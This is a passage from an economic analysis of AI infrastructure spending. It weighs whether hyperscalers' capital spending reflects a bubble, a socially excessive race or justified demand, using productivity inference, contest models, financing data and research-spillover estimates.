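| Free cash flow, year 2 | −170 | −185 |
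| Free cash flow, year 3 | −310 | −355 |
| Total earned per $100 over six years | 180 | 90 |

The purchases in the middle column return about 20 percent a year, while those in the last column never recover their cost. Cash flow falls steeply in both cases, and the difference between them is small compared with the spending after three years and becomes obvious only once spending stops growing. S&P Global Ratings expects six large AI spenders, these four plus Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only around 2029.

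The fall in cash flow shows how much the companies now rely on future revenue. They could once have paid for a mistake out of current earnings, but as their outflows grow, they will need more outside money.

### Inferring the opportunity from the spending

Wachter and Wachter reverse the test. They do not ask whether revenue forecasts justify the investment, but how productive AI would have to be for the investment to make sense. Wachter and Wachter start with a standard equation for the AI sector's output Y:

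Y = z^(1−α)·K^α

K is the sector's capital, z is its productivity, and α, which they set at one-third, determines how much output depends on capital. A company that maximises profit keeps adding capital until the last dollar's expected yearly product equals its yearly cost:

α·(z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

The cost is the return r that investors require plus the rate δ at which capital loses value. Wachter and Wachter use 15 percent for r and 25 percent for δ, which corresponds to a four-year life for chips and servers. Each dollar of capital therefore has to produce 40 cents a year. New equipment worth $730 billion has to produce $292 billion in the first year, almost the same as the three-year figure in the first table.

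If r and δ stay the same, the equation implies that K rises in proportion to z. Firms in a sector that becomes twice as productive will want twice as much capital, so the growth in desired capital shows how much productivity has grown.

Wachter and Wachter then estimate how much capital the companies want. They assume that the $155 billion of capex in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. Since a quarter of the capital wears out each year, the initial stock was $620 billion. If m is the rise in productivity, total investment over the four years from 2024 to 2027 has to replace a year's wear on the old stock, expand the stock by a factor of m, and replace three years' wear on the larger stock:

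total investment = 620·[0.25 + (m − 1) + 3·0.25·m]

Total investment is $2,452 billion, the sum of 226, 381, 755 and an estimated 1,090. Solving for m gives about 2.7, which means the companies are investing as if AI-sector productivity had risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

The result depends only moderately on the inputs. The same formula gives an m of 3.0 if equipment lasts three years and 2.3 if it lasts six. Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figure themselves because no company had issued formal guidance. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, m would be about 2.4. Higher component prices can also make m too large, because they raise spending without adding equipment.

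To turn this into economic growth, Wachter and Wachter add two more jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50 percent chance of occurring.

| Further jumps | Probability | AI's contribution to GDP by 2030, percentage points | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5 | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20 | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58 | 39% |

Only the 5-point figure follows from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent chance because it represents maximum uncertainty, so the higher figures describe what could happen if AI keeps improving in large jumps. Even 5 points is far above estimates built up from the tasks AI can perform. Wachter and Wachter cite one such estimate, by Daron Acemoglu, of about 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity over ten years.

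The forecast for the years after 2030 relies on share prices. Subtracting the American stock market's dividend yield of about 1 percent from an assumed real return of 8 percent gives expected growth of 7 percent a year. A 4 percent chance each year of a jump of the same size would produce that growth. A stock market bubble would inflate this part of the forecast, because high share prices lower the dividend yield.

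Low productivity growth so far does not refute the model. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that general-purpose technologies, which affect many industries, typically attract heavy investment before anyone can measure the gains.

### Why spending cannot reveal social value

The model assumes that the last dollar invested earns exactly the return investors require. Wachter and Wachter call this assumption conservative, because firms that expected to earn more would have to believe in a larger rise in productivity. But this rise is only what managers believe has happened. If they are wrong, the investment loses money and the expected growth does not occur. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* observes that investment is a good measure of companies' beliefs, but that estimating productivity from it requires assumptions about matters such as market power.

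Even an accurate forecast of a company's revenue would not measure the value to society, because it includes revenue the company expects to take from its rivals. In the hypothetical race from the first section, four firms invest $306 billion, and the last dollar invested brings in one dollar of revenue but creates only 57 cents of new value. Someone who assumed that it created a full dollar of value would overestimate A, the size of the opportunity.

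| | Race | Large market |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, $ billion | 306 | 306 |
| Size of the opportunity inferred from investment | 35 | 35 |
| True size of the opportunity | 20 | 40 |
| Error | 75% too high | 12.5% too low |

The inference gives the same answer in both cases. That answer is too high in the race, because it counts business taken from competitors as new value, and too low in the large market, because it omits the value that customers receive without paying for it.

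Wachter and Wachter acknowledge the problem. They cite Dasgupta and Stiglitz on races and note that the five companies are building for overlapping markets and may expect market shares that add up to more than 100 percent. They also mention reasons companies might invest less, such as cautious managers and the desire to protect a monopoly.

To see how much racing might matter, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity ranges from 2.0 times at Amazon to 6.1 times at Oracle, and they conclude that the implied rise is high even for individual companies.

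This does not rule out racing as an explanation. Suppose five equal companies share a market that is not growing, and each expects to raise its share from 20 to 54 percent. Each would want 2.7 times as much equipment, and the model's estimate of productivity would rise by a factor of 2.7 even though actual productivity had not risen. One would also expect a high figure like Oracle's from a small company trying to take customers from larger ones, though it could equally come from serving new customers.

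Wachter and Wachter's comparison with American railways has a similar limit. The network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to a peak of 254,000 in 1916, and some 63 percent of it eventually disappeared, decades after the boom. GDP per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. The railways were clearly worth building, but these figures do not show whether building fewer competing lines, or building them later, would have brought most of the gain at a lower cost. Track could also stay usable for many years until demand arrived, whereas most chips bought in 2026 will be obsolete by the early 2030s.

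### How much demand can explain without a race

Defenders of the spending can reply that strong demand would support much of it even if no company were racing, and there is good evidence for this. All three large cloud providers are growing by at least 39 percent a year, so they cannot be growing mainly at each other's expense. Their margins are high, customers take new capacity almost as soon as it is ready, and Anthropic pays extra for computing it can use immediately.

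However, a single supplier might expand much less. In the constructed large market, it would invest $100 billion to keep its revenue per dollar high, while four suppliers would invest $306 billion. Rivalry accounts for two-thirds of the four suppliers' spending, but all of that extra spending benefits society because the total is still below the social optimum of $400 billion. Showing that demand alone cannot explain the capex would therefore not prove that the capex was excessive.

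Some of the demand also comes from labs that may themselves be racing. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025. Of that, $10.6 billion was for research and development, probably mostly model training, and about $6 billion was for serving customers. If OpenAI trains new models mainly to stay ahead of its rivals, 62 percent of the revenue Microsoft records from OpenAI is spending on the race.

Demand therefore explains spending on computing that serves paying users better than it explains spending on computing that develops the next model. Cloud companies could make the two easier to separate by reporting how much revenue they receive from frontier labs and how much of it pays for research. Demand would explain much more of the construction if most of the cloud companies' growth came from banks, manufacturers and other businesses that use AI in their own work than if it came from the labs'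 training budgets.

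## Telling a bubble from a race

The labs pay for training with money from both customers and investors, and the investors may be wrong about how much AI will earn. A bubble requires such a mistake, but a race does not. In the constructed race from the first section, the four firms forecast their revenue correctly and still invest three times the social optimum.

A bubble can form without rivals. Suppose a single firm captures all the value it creates and believes the opportunity, A, is 40 when it is 20. It invests $400 billion, four times the optimum. It still breaks even, because its most useful projects earn enough to cover the losses on the rest.

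Races and bubbles can also reinforce each other. Suppose four labs compete for a $1 trillion prize, and each lab's investors give their lab a 40 percent chance of winning. The four valuations add up to $1.6 trillion, although each group of investors is only somewhat too optimistic. The labs can then spend the investors' money bidding against each other for chips, which makes the race more expensive.

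### Would a company invest if its rivals stopped?

A company that keeps building when its rivals stop may still be racing. In the constructed race, each firm invests about $77 billion. If three of them cut back to $25 billion each, the fourth would raise its investment to about $118 billion, because it would have more to win.

A better question is whether the investment would pay off if the company could serve only customers no one else would have served. Much of the new cloud capacity probably would, since customers are waiting for it and all three large providers are growing fast. The answer is less clear for model training, because lab leaders have said they would slow down if the others did. Neither answer rules out a bubble, because a company with inflated forecasts also expects plenty of new customers.

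### Do share prices require implausible profits?

The price-earnings ratio (P/E) is a company's share price divided by its yearly earnings per share. If the company pays no dividends and investors want a yearly return r, its earnings have to multiply over ten years by

(1 + r)^10 × (P/E today ÷ P/E in ten years)

The table shows the yearly growth this requires if the P/E ends at 18.

| P/E today | Growth needed for an 8% return | Growth needed for a 6% return |
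|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| 30 | 13.7% | 11.6% |
| 40 | 17.0% | 14.8% |

A company that earns $150 billion a year and trades at 30 times earnings would have to be earning about $540 billion a year in ten years' time to return 8 percent a year to its shareholders. BIS found that the share prices of the largest companies imply growth well above what those companies have achieved in the past. The implied growth often exceeds even the rapid growth of some technology companies over their fairly short histories.

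The stakes have grown because AI companies now make up a larger share of the stock market. They accounted for 24 percent of American market value in 2022 and 40 percent in 2025 (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the global economy*).

Profits have grown too, which counts against a simple bubble. According to *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升* (后, 2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) thinks profits at the core AI companies have eased the pressure on valuations. In its November stability report, as summarised by 第一财经, the Federal Reserve found that the ratio of American share prices to expected earnings had fallen over the past year because expected earnings had risen, but was still above its historical median. Later that month, the Bank of England also considered share prices still high on some measures, despite a recent sharp drop (now 財經).

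Prices can also be high because investors accept a low return. The Federal Reserve found that the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds is near the bottom of its historical range. In the table, an investor who accepts a 6 percent return can justify paying 30 times earnings with a growth forecast of 11.6 percent, while one who wants 8 percent needs a forecast of 13.7 percent. So high prices do not prove that investors' forecasts are absurd, though prices would still fall if investors became more cautious.

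The profits that the large listed companies need look difficult but possible to earn. Earning them would show that the spending was not a bubble, but it could still be a socially excessive race, because some of the money may be profit that rivals would otherwise have earned.

### Does the spending depend on outside money?

Spending on AI computing depends on outside money much more than it did in 2024. From January through November 2026, Amazon issued about $99 billion of bonds, Alphabet about $80 billion, Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, and Microsoft none, according to Brill's *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026). The total of $229 billion equals about 29 percent of the five companies' expected capital spending for the year. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers' AI-related bonds to exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and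 Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial Stability*, 2026).

Totals that include other borrowers are larger. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt that year to pay for advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. 第一财经 reports that this borrowing grew from less than 6 percent to about 31 percent of investment-grade bonds issued by non-financial companies. Rating agencies consider investment-grade bonds relatively safe.

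Brill, who manages such bonds at the investment firm Invesco, thinks the debt is less alarming than it looks. Hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation have risen by $323 billion. But his funds may hold some of this debt, and his measure of earnings makes companies that buy chips look more profitable than they are, because it excludes depreciation and interest. If a company borrows $100 for chips that earn $20 a year for five years, this measure rises by $20, although the chips earn back only their price and leave nothing to pay the interest.

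Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. If they lost access to new money in 2027 and did not draw on their savings, they would have to cut that year's capex, which Wachter and Wachter estimate at $1,090 billion, by just under a fifth. That would hurt their suppliers, but most of the spending would continue. OpenAI, whose losses exceed its revenue, would have to cut much more. S&P likewise expects credit to remain available in 2027 but thinks weaker borrowers could pay more and lose access sooner, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026).

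### What lenders' terms reveal

A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a government. Brill puts the average for investment-grade American companies at a little under 0.8 percentage points, which is low. Oracle's spread has widened. *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade Bond Market* (2026), from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, reports an IMF finding that hyperscalers' spreads have risen by about 0.3 percentage points more than the average since April. On $229 billion of bonds, the increase adds about $0.7 billion a year in interest, too little to change the companies' building plans.

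Low credit spreads are weak evidence that the data centres are worth building, because Amazon can repay lenders with income from its shops, and Alphabet with income from advertising, even if the AI investment fails. Rising spreads are also compatible with high share prices. Greater uncertainty can worry lenders and still attract shareholders, because shareholders gain if AI does extremely well, while lenders only get their money back.

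Lenders have also become choosier about AI projects. Brill reports that they want faster repayment, stronger lease protections and finished buildings rather than construction sites. In a careless boom, one would expect terms to loosen. But BIS found that private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, make larger loans to AI and information technology companies than to other borrowers, on broadly similar terms. This suggests the funds may not be charging for the extra risk.

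Much of the exposure is off balance sheet. The Federal Reserve estimates that companies have made about $3 trillion of future lease commitments and guarantees for data centres (财联社), nearly three times the outstanding public debt for advanced computing. These commitments are not equivalent to debt, since a tenant gets the use of a building and a guarantor pays only if someone else defaults. Many leases also have exit clauses that protect the hyperscaler, but if it leaves, the owner and its lenders have to find another tenant when few companies want data centre space.

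Chipmakers take a similar risk when they guarantee the resale value of their chips. Suppose a chipmaker promises a lender that a $30,000 chip will still be worth $15,000 in three years. If the chip then sells for $5,000, the chipmaker must pay the lender $10,000 just when its own sales are weak.

### One circular deal, payment by payment

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia chips.

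| Possible source of Anthropic's $30 billion | Amount | Independent demand? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's investment | Up to $5 billion | No. Microsoft gets its own money back as revenue. |
| Nvidia's investment | Up to $10 billion | No. It is new money for Microsoft, but some returns to Nvidia when Microsoft buys chips. |
| Anthropic's customers, other investors and lenders | At least $15 billion | Only the part that customers pay. |

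The two suppliers could thus fund up to half of the purchase, but Anthropic hardly needs their money. Although the commitment has since grown, its average yearly cost is only about a tenth of what Anthropic's customers currently pay in a year, so independent demand is enough to support this deal, taken alone. However, Anthropic's commitments total $895 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, they would cost more each year than its current revenue, so they depend on growth that has not happened yet.

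*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 circular deals since 2023. In these deals, AI companies received about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, and promised their suppliers $1.4 trillion of revenue in exchange. Even if all the equity came from suppliers and went back to them, it would cover only 21 percent of the promised revenue. The debt could cover another 46 percent, but the AI companies have to repay it with interest. Unless these companies raise more money from investors, their customers will eventually have to provide at least $1.1 trillion, or lenders will lose money.

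Circular deals also concentrate losses. If Anthropic failed, Microsoft would lose a large customer as well as its investment, while an ordinary shareholder would lose only the investment. In April, the IMF judged that circular financing had only a modest effect on financial stability. By October, it listed an AI-driven market correction, which such deals could worsen, among its three main risks.

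A chipmaker's investment in a lab that buys its chips doesn't prove that there is a bubble. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and the loans are sound if the buyers have jobs. A chipmaker may also understand a lab's prospects better than a bank does, and its shares in the lab give it part of any success. In a race, it may also invest to keep a promising customer from signing with a rival. But such financing can make demand look stronger than it is. In the late 1990s, Lucent and other equipment makers lent new telephone companies money to buy equipment, and many of those companies ran out of money and failed because they had too few paying customers.

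### Railways, fibre and chips

BIS compares the AI boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the enthusiasm for electrification in the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. Each began with a real technological breakthrough, attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify, and ended in a recession. We cannot infer from this comparison how likely an AI bust is, because BIS picked booms that had ended badly.

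| | British railways, 1840s | American telecoms, late 1990s | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment at its highest, relative to GDP | About 7% | A little over 1% | 0.8% for American data centres and hardware factories; 2.4% for the five companies' worldwide capex |
| What investors lost | Railway shares fell by about two-thirds from 1845 to 1850 | The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 78% from 2000 to 2002 | Not yet known |
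| What users kept | About 6,000 miles of line by 1850, up from about 2,000 in 1844 | A large surplus of fibre, which later carried cheap internet traffic | Buildings, power connections, trained models and know-how |

The two AI figures differ because Aldasoro and colleagues count construction and equipment inside the United States, while the larger figure compares worldwide spending, some of it unrelated to AI, with American GDP. On either measure, AI spending is far smaller than spending in the railway mania was. It may already be larger than in the telecom boom, and the Federal Reserve thinks its pace could soon exceed the pace of the 1990s.

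Railway investors had often paid only a deposit on their shares and owed the rest in instalments, so they had to keep paying as prices fell. AI companies' purchase commitments could have a similar effect.

The biggest difference is how long the assets stay useful. Engineers can send far more data through old fibre by putting better lasers and receivers at each end, and newer trains can run on old track. A chip cannot be upgraded this way. It also takes up electricity and space that a newer chip would use to do more work, so its owner may replace it while it still runs.

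Suppose demand vanished for six years just after a company had finished a one-gigawatt data centre. At the prices given earlier, the company would have paid $28 billion for equipment, $11 billion for the building and $2 billion for power connections. If the equipment loses its value evenly over 6 years, the building over 25 and the power connections over 40, about $10 billion of the original $41 billion would remain when demand returned. The same sum spent on track or fibre that lasts 40 years would still be worth about $35 billion.

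The power connection might even gain value, since new ones can take years to get, but an old building may need new cooling before it can house newer chips. Users would also keep any open models they had downloaded. Second-hand chips would give them a few years of cheap computing after a bust, whereas the telecom bust left them fibre they could use for decades.

### Can a bubble be useful?

A bubble could make up for under-investment by companies that collect too little of the value they create. A commentary summarised by Caixin Global argues that the American stock market bubble corrects this natural tendency to under-invest in AI, and that China, whose stock market is more subdued, needs state-backed finance to correct it.

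The constructed example shows when this works. It again has four firms, A = 20, β = 0.5 and an optimum of $100 billion, but now the firms may overestimate A.

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2/7 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment if forecasts are accurate, $ billion | 77 | 25 |
| Society's net benefit at that level, $ billion | 98 | 75 |
| Overestimate that brings investment to the optimum | 14% | 100% |
| Overestimate above which the bubble does more harm than good | 29% | 200% |

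When firms collect half the value, an ideal bubble adds less than $2 billion to society's net benefit, and a bubble does harm once firms overestimate the opportunity by more than 29 percent. When they collect two-sevenths, the average for R&D in Bloom and colleagues' data, an ideal bubble adds $25 billion, and firms can overestimate the opportunity almost threefold before a bubble leaves society worse off. The argument for a bubble is therefore much stronger for research that others can copy than for data centres, whose owners charge for their use.

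The table doesn't cover the effects of a bust. When AI spending falls, suppliers and their workers suffer first, including the construction contractors, whose balance sheets BIS describes as comparatively weak. Households hold more of their wealth in shares than they did in the 1990s, so a crash would probably cut their spending more. Lenders that have lost money on AI may also refuse credit to small companies unconnected to it. Even a levelling-off in AI investment would slow American GDP growth, since such investment supplied nearly half of that growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Caixin Global.

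A bust can also undo the bubble's benefit. Suppose θ is 0.5, a bubble raises investment to the ideal $100 billion for one year, and frightened investors provide only $50 billion the next. Society's net benefit over the two years is about $191 billion, compared with $197 billion if investment had stayed at its ordinary level of $77 billion a year.

Investors in a bubble lose more than society does, because part of what they lose goes to users as cheap capacity. But they have no particular reason to fund the work with the largest spillovers. Officials can direct public research grants to that work, although they make mistakes too, and according to the commentary, some redundant projects are worth accepting.

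### What a crash would prove

A crash would show that investors had expected more than they got, but not that companies had spent more than was good for society. In the example with θ = 2/7, firms that believe the opportunity is twice its true size invest the socially optimal $100 billion. They earn only $57 billion in revenue and lose $43 billion, probably causing their share prices to crash and some lenders to fail. Society still gets $200 billion of value from the $100 billion investment.

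Share prices can also crash for reasons unrelated to AI. Vamvakidis and Wu note that higher government bond yields would reduce the value of AI companies, and this could happen without any change in their expected profits. Prices can also fall because investments that were sensible when they were made turned out badly.

If no crash comes, the companies may simply have been right about their profits. The four firms in the constructed race are also right about theirs. They repay every lender and give shareholders no reason to sell, yet they invest far more than is good for society.

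## Estimating the gap between private and social value

Economists have to use models to estimate how far spending is from the social optimum, because they couldn't infer it from profits or a crash. Models of contests suggest that AI companies invest too much, but studies of research in general suggest that companies invest too little.

### The BIS contest model

*The AI investment race*, by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, provides the most direct estimate. It models firms that commit capital to win one of a few dominant positions, and compares their investment with the level that the technology's social returns would justify. Under a conservative baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times that level. This rises to about three times when demand is less elastic, meaning that buyers purchase only a little more when the price falls.

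When demand is inelastic, extra capacity mostly lowers the price. Total revenue hardly grows, so most of the revenue a firm gains by investing comes from its rivals.

Rungcharoenkitkul chose the model's inputs to match data from company accounts and disclosed deals. Accounts are a good source for debts and for the stakes that companies hold in each other, but a poor one for how strongly investment determines market share, on which any contest estimate depends.

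In the model, a firm that commits early gets a head start, but rushing to commit also makes a bust more likely. Debt makes the bust worse because firms may have to sell specialised chips at low prices to repay lenders. Part of the fall in price is a transfer to the buyers, but society loses if the chips stand idle.

Debt can also encourage the original investment. *The AI investment race* cites Brander and Lewis, who showed in 1986 that limited liability can make indebted firms compete more aggressively. Suppose a $100 million project is equally likely to return $150 million or $40 million, so it loses $5 million on average. If the owners put in $30 million and borrow the rest without interest, they get $80 million in the good case and nothing in the bad one, for an average gain of $10 million. The lenders lose $15 million on average. Lenders who understood the risk would demand $100 million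 back in the good case, and the owners would then drop the project. Debt therefore causes this kind of over-investment only when lenders charge too little for risk.

### How much depends on the contest

A simplified contest shows which results come from the winner-take-most assumption. It adds one parameter, m, to the constructed example from the first section. Firm i's share of the sector's revenue is now

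x_i^m / (x_1^m + … + x_n^m)

If one firm spends 1 percent more than another, its share is about m percent larger. With total revenue of A·X^β, each firm invests until

A·X^(β−1)·[m(n−1) + β]/n = 1

The m term is revenue taken from rivals, and the β term is the firm's part of the new revenue. If the firms wanted to maximise their combined profit, they would set βA·X^(β−1) equal to 1. Dividing one level of investment by the other gives

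actual investment / best joint investment = {[m(n−1) + β]/(nβ)}^(1/(1−β))

When revenue comes from selling capacity at a single price, β = 1 − 1/ε, where ε is the elasticity of demand. The table shows the ratio for four firms.

| How strongly spending determines market share (m) | Demand elasticity of 2 (β = 0.5) | Demand elasticity of 4/3 (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.65 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
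| 1 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

With m set at 0.65 to match the BIS baseline, making demand less elastic raises the ratio to 2.9, close to the BIS figure of three. But a modest change in m has just as large an effect. At an elasticity of 2, lowering m to 0.5 eliminates the over-investment, while raising it to 1 doubles total investment, to 3.1 times the best joint level.

These ratios include only the firms' revenue as a benefit. At an elasticity of 2, the over-investment in the middle row would disappear if users gained 23 cents beyond what they pay for each dollar of revenue. At 4/3, they would need to gain $1.20. With a single price, users would gain $1 at an elasticity of 2 and $3 at 4/3, so investment would be too low in both cases. This correction applies to the BIS estimate only to the extent that its efficient level leaves out users' gain.

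If a company sells its last hour of computing for more than it cost to provide, the customer values that hour at more than its cost. Profitable firms can still over-invest, but only if selling at a profit does not mean that the investment is worth its cost to society. They may spend on duplicated research that adds no capacity, or pay too much for speed. Their customers may themselves be racing, or outsiders may bear some of the costs. Firms may also be able to charge each customer nearly the full value of the service, as in the constructed race.

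### Is AI a winner-take-most market?

The evidence is mixed. According to the OECD, a model typically stays among the best for its quality and price for only a few months. The companies at the frontier change often, which suggests strong competition. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) summarises an argument that large models lack the network effects that gave older internet platforms their monopolies, so AI firms collect much less value than they create.

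A company can also keep its customers after losing its technical lead, because a business that has built its software around one AI system may have to rebuild much of it to change supplier. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) think the most likely outcome is that these switching costs keep today's leading groups of companies dominant even when better alternatives appear.

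*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds two other ways a lead can last. Users' prompts and corrections help a company improve its model, and a company with a better model can use it to write the code for the next one.

A short lead makes one decisive victory less likely, though firms may still compete for a new prize every few months. An estimate that spending is three times the efficient level is hard to defend if losing one round does a firm little harm.

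### Revenue minus investment

BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of its annual report, uses a contest model to calculate "net economic surplus", which is revenue minus capital expenditure and debt service. The calculation covers total AI investment of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. In one scenario, AI earns its full expected revenue. In the other, its productivity falls by half and investors withdraw part of their financing. The surplus shrinks as competition pushes investment up, and could turn negative in adverse scenarios.

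Despite its name, this surplus does not measure social value. It leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay, and it subtracts two transfers, interest paid to lenders and suppliers' excess profits. In the hypothetical example below, companies borrow $100 billion for data centres and pay $10 billion in interest. As in the earlier estimate, a third of the construction spending is a transfer to suppliers.

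| Billions of dollars | AI delivers | Revenue and users' gains halve |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 120 | 60 |
| Revenue minus capex and interest | +10 | −50 |
| Users' gain beyond what they pay | 30 | 15 |
| Resource cost | 67 | 67 |
| Society's net benefit | +83 | +8 |

Investors would regard the second case as a disaster, although society comes out slightly ahead. The measure can also be too favourable. If AI companies took $20 billion of the $60 billion from newspapers or other businesses outside the sector, society would lose $12 billion. The measure does avoid the common error of counting revenue that AI companies take from each other as a social gain, because those transfers cancel out across the whole sector.

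### What companies' research is worth to others

The best evidence of under-investment comes from a 2013 study of American firms by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, who separated knowledge that helps other firms from competition that hurts them. They measured how similar two firms' technology is by comparing the fields of their patents, and how directly the firms compete by comparing the industries in which they sell. A computer maker and a chip designer, for example, may use similar technology but have different customers.

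For each firm i, they then added up other firms' accumulated research, G, in two ways:

knowledge pool = Σ (technological similarity of i and j) × G_j

rivalry pool = Σ (product-market overlap of i and j) × G_j

If knowledge spills over, a firm should become more productive when its knowledge pool grows. If rivals steal business, its market value should fall when its rivalry pool grows. The researchers found both effects, and the spillovers were larger. To check that the research caused these effects, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives that made research cheaper for some firms than for others.

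An extra dollar of accumulated research returned about 21 cents a year to the firm that did the research and 55 cents to society. The 21 cents includes profit taken from rivals. An update by Lucking and colleagues estimated the two returns at about 14 and 58 cents.

Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoided tracing spillovers between firms altogether. They assumed that research causes all growth in output per person. If one year's research raises output permanently by a fraction g, society discounts the future at rate r, and research costs a fraction s of output, each dollar of research is worth

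(g/r)/s

With growth of 1.8 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent and research spending of 2.7 percent of output, the estimated social return is about $13 per dollar of research spending. The estimate is lower if other investment causes part of the growth or if new ideas take years to spread, but Jones and Summers still found large returns after adjusting for such factors.

Their figure is an average, so it is little help in judging whether a fourth lab should repeat an experiment. Bloom and colleagues estimate the return on an extra dollar, which is more relevant, but their estimate covers ordinary firms at ordinary levels of spending. AI companies are expanding much faster, and their returns may diminish as they grow.

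### Do research estimates apply to data centres?

Because knowledge spreads between firms but chip time does not, the estimates apply much better to the chips that labs use for experiments than to those that serve customers.

The five biggest labs probably used less than a quarter of the world's AI computing for research in 2025. As a rough calculation, suppose a quarter of AI spending is research that has Bloom and colleagues' ratio of social to private returns, about 2.6, and the rest creates exactly as much value as it earns. Each dollar of private return then comes with about $1.40 of social return. If the rest creates only 57 cents of value per dollar earned, as in the constructed race, the social return falls to about $1.08. Research spillovers could therefore just offset a race to build capacity for customers, but not if the ratio for AI research were below about 2.3.

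Secrecy could push the ratio below that level, although rivals' success at copying suggests that a lot of knowledge leaks out. Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms produce lower social returns because they tend to work in technological niches, where few other firms can use their discoveries. Large AI labs are in the opposite position, since many companies work on closely related problems.

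Data centres can produce spillovers too. A biologist who uses rented computing to find a new drug target may help other researchers, but the cloud company collects only the rent. However, Kshirsagar and Chen argue that chips left over from a bust would become obsolete too soon to help new competitors much.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, uses AI's possible future effects on the economy to calculate the path of investment that is best for people's consumption over time. In the model, more computing and better algorithms let AI do a larger share of the tasks that people do now. This raises output, part of which pays for more computing. With the model's default settings, the best path involved investing many times what companies were spending when the model came out.

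The result depends on the assumption that enough computing will eventually automate nearly all work. In a hypothetical example, investing an extra $1 trillion now brings forward by one year a technology that adds $20 trillion a year to world output. The investment is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 5 percent, so an economist who thinks the chance is 1 percent would reject it. GATE therefore shows only that investment far above today's level could make sense. It also doesn't test for racing, because it calculates how much to spend in total, and companies could waste part of any total by duplicating each other's work.

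### What users gain

*AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (Collis and Brynjolfsson, 2025) estimates users' gains directly, by asking Americans whether they would give up generative AI for a month in exchange for various sums of money. Users wanted $98 on average. With 82 million users, this comes to about $97 billion for 2024. Four leading companies took in only about $7 billion in American revenue from generative AI that year, so users seem to have received most of the value.

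The estimate is old for such a fast-growing product, and a survey answer is less reliable than a real purchase. A bigger problem is that the estimate measures what people would lose without any AI. A user might demand $98 to give up every chatbot but only $3 to accept last year's version. The second figure is more relevant to whether companies should build another data centre.

Some of the $98 may also come from competition between users. A job applicant may want AI mainly because other applicants have it. If they all write better letters and the same person gets the job, the group gains little, although each applicant would pay to avoid being the only one without AI.

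Productivity studies capture gains at work, which household surveys can miss. BIS reports that AI often saves 20 to 50 percent of the time that particular tasks take, but that most estimates of the extra growth in whole economies are below 1 percentage point a year. The effect on growth is much smaller because firms adopt AI slowly and many tasks still need people.

Even a small increase in growth can add up. American output is about $31 trillion a year, so growing 0.1 percentage points faster for ten years would leave annual output about $310 billion higher, and growing half a point faster would leave it about $1.6 trillion higher. By comparison, the equipment that the four largest companies are buying in 2026 needs to earn $168 billion to $294 billion a year before running costs. Adding AI companies' revenue to these productivity gains would double-count part of the benefit. If a law firm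 saves $500 of labour with a $100 subscription, the total benefit is $500, of which the law firm keeps $400 and the AI company receives $100.

### Electricity and pollution

BIS notes that demand for computing is already pushing up electricity prices. Monitoring Analytics, which watches the market run by PJM, America's largest grid operator, attributed to data centres $9.3 billion of the cost of reserving power-plant capacity for 2025–26. Most households cannot avoid paying a share of these costs.

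Much of this money is a transfer from electricity customers to the owners of existing power plants. The transfer matters for fairness, but it does not use up resources. The resource costs are the fuel, new plants and power lines that data centres require, and the uses of electricity that other customers give up. If a data centre pays all of these costs, electricity pricing gives it no reason to overbuild. But if the grid operator spreads the cost of a new power line over all its customers, the data centre pays too little for its own expansion.

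Pollution is a clearer case. A one-gigawatt data centre that runs on gas at 80 percent of capacity uses about 7 terawatt-hours a year. At 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and an assumed $200 of damage per tonne, it causes about $560 million of climate damage a year. Its equipment, building and power connection cost about $8 billion a year at the prices given earlier, so the unpaid damage adds about 7 percent to that cost.

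In the simplified contest with an elasticity of 2, raising the cost by 7 percent lowers the efficient level of investment by about 13 percent. Investment that was 1.5 times the old efficient level would then be about 1.7 times the new one. Pollution makes over-investment worse, but its harm is too small to outweigh large benefits to users. The harm would be larger near cities if the plants also polluted the air people breathe, and much smaller with nuclear or solar power.

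### Speed against safety

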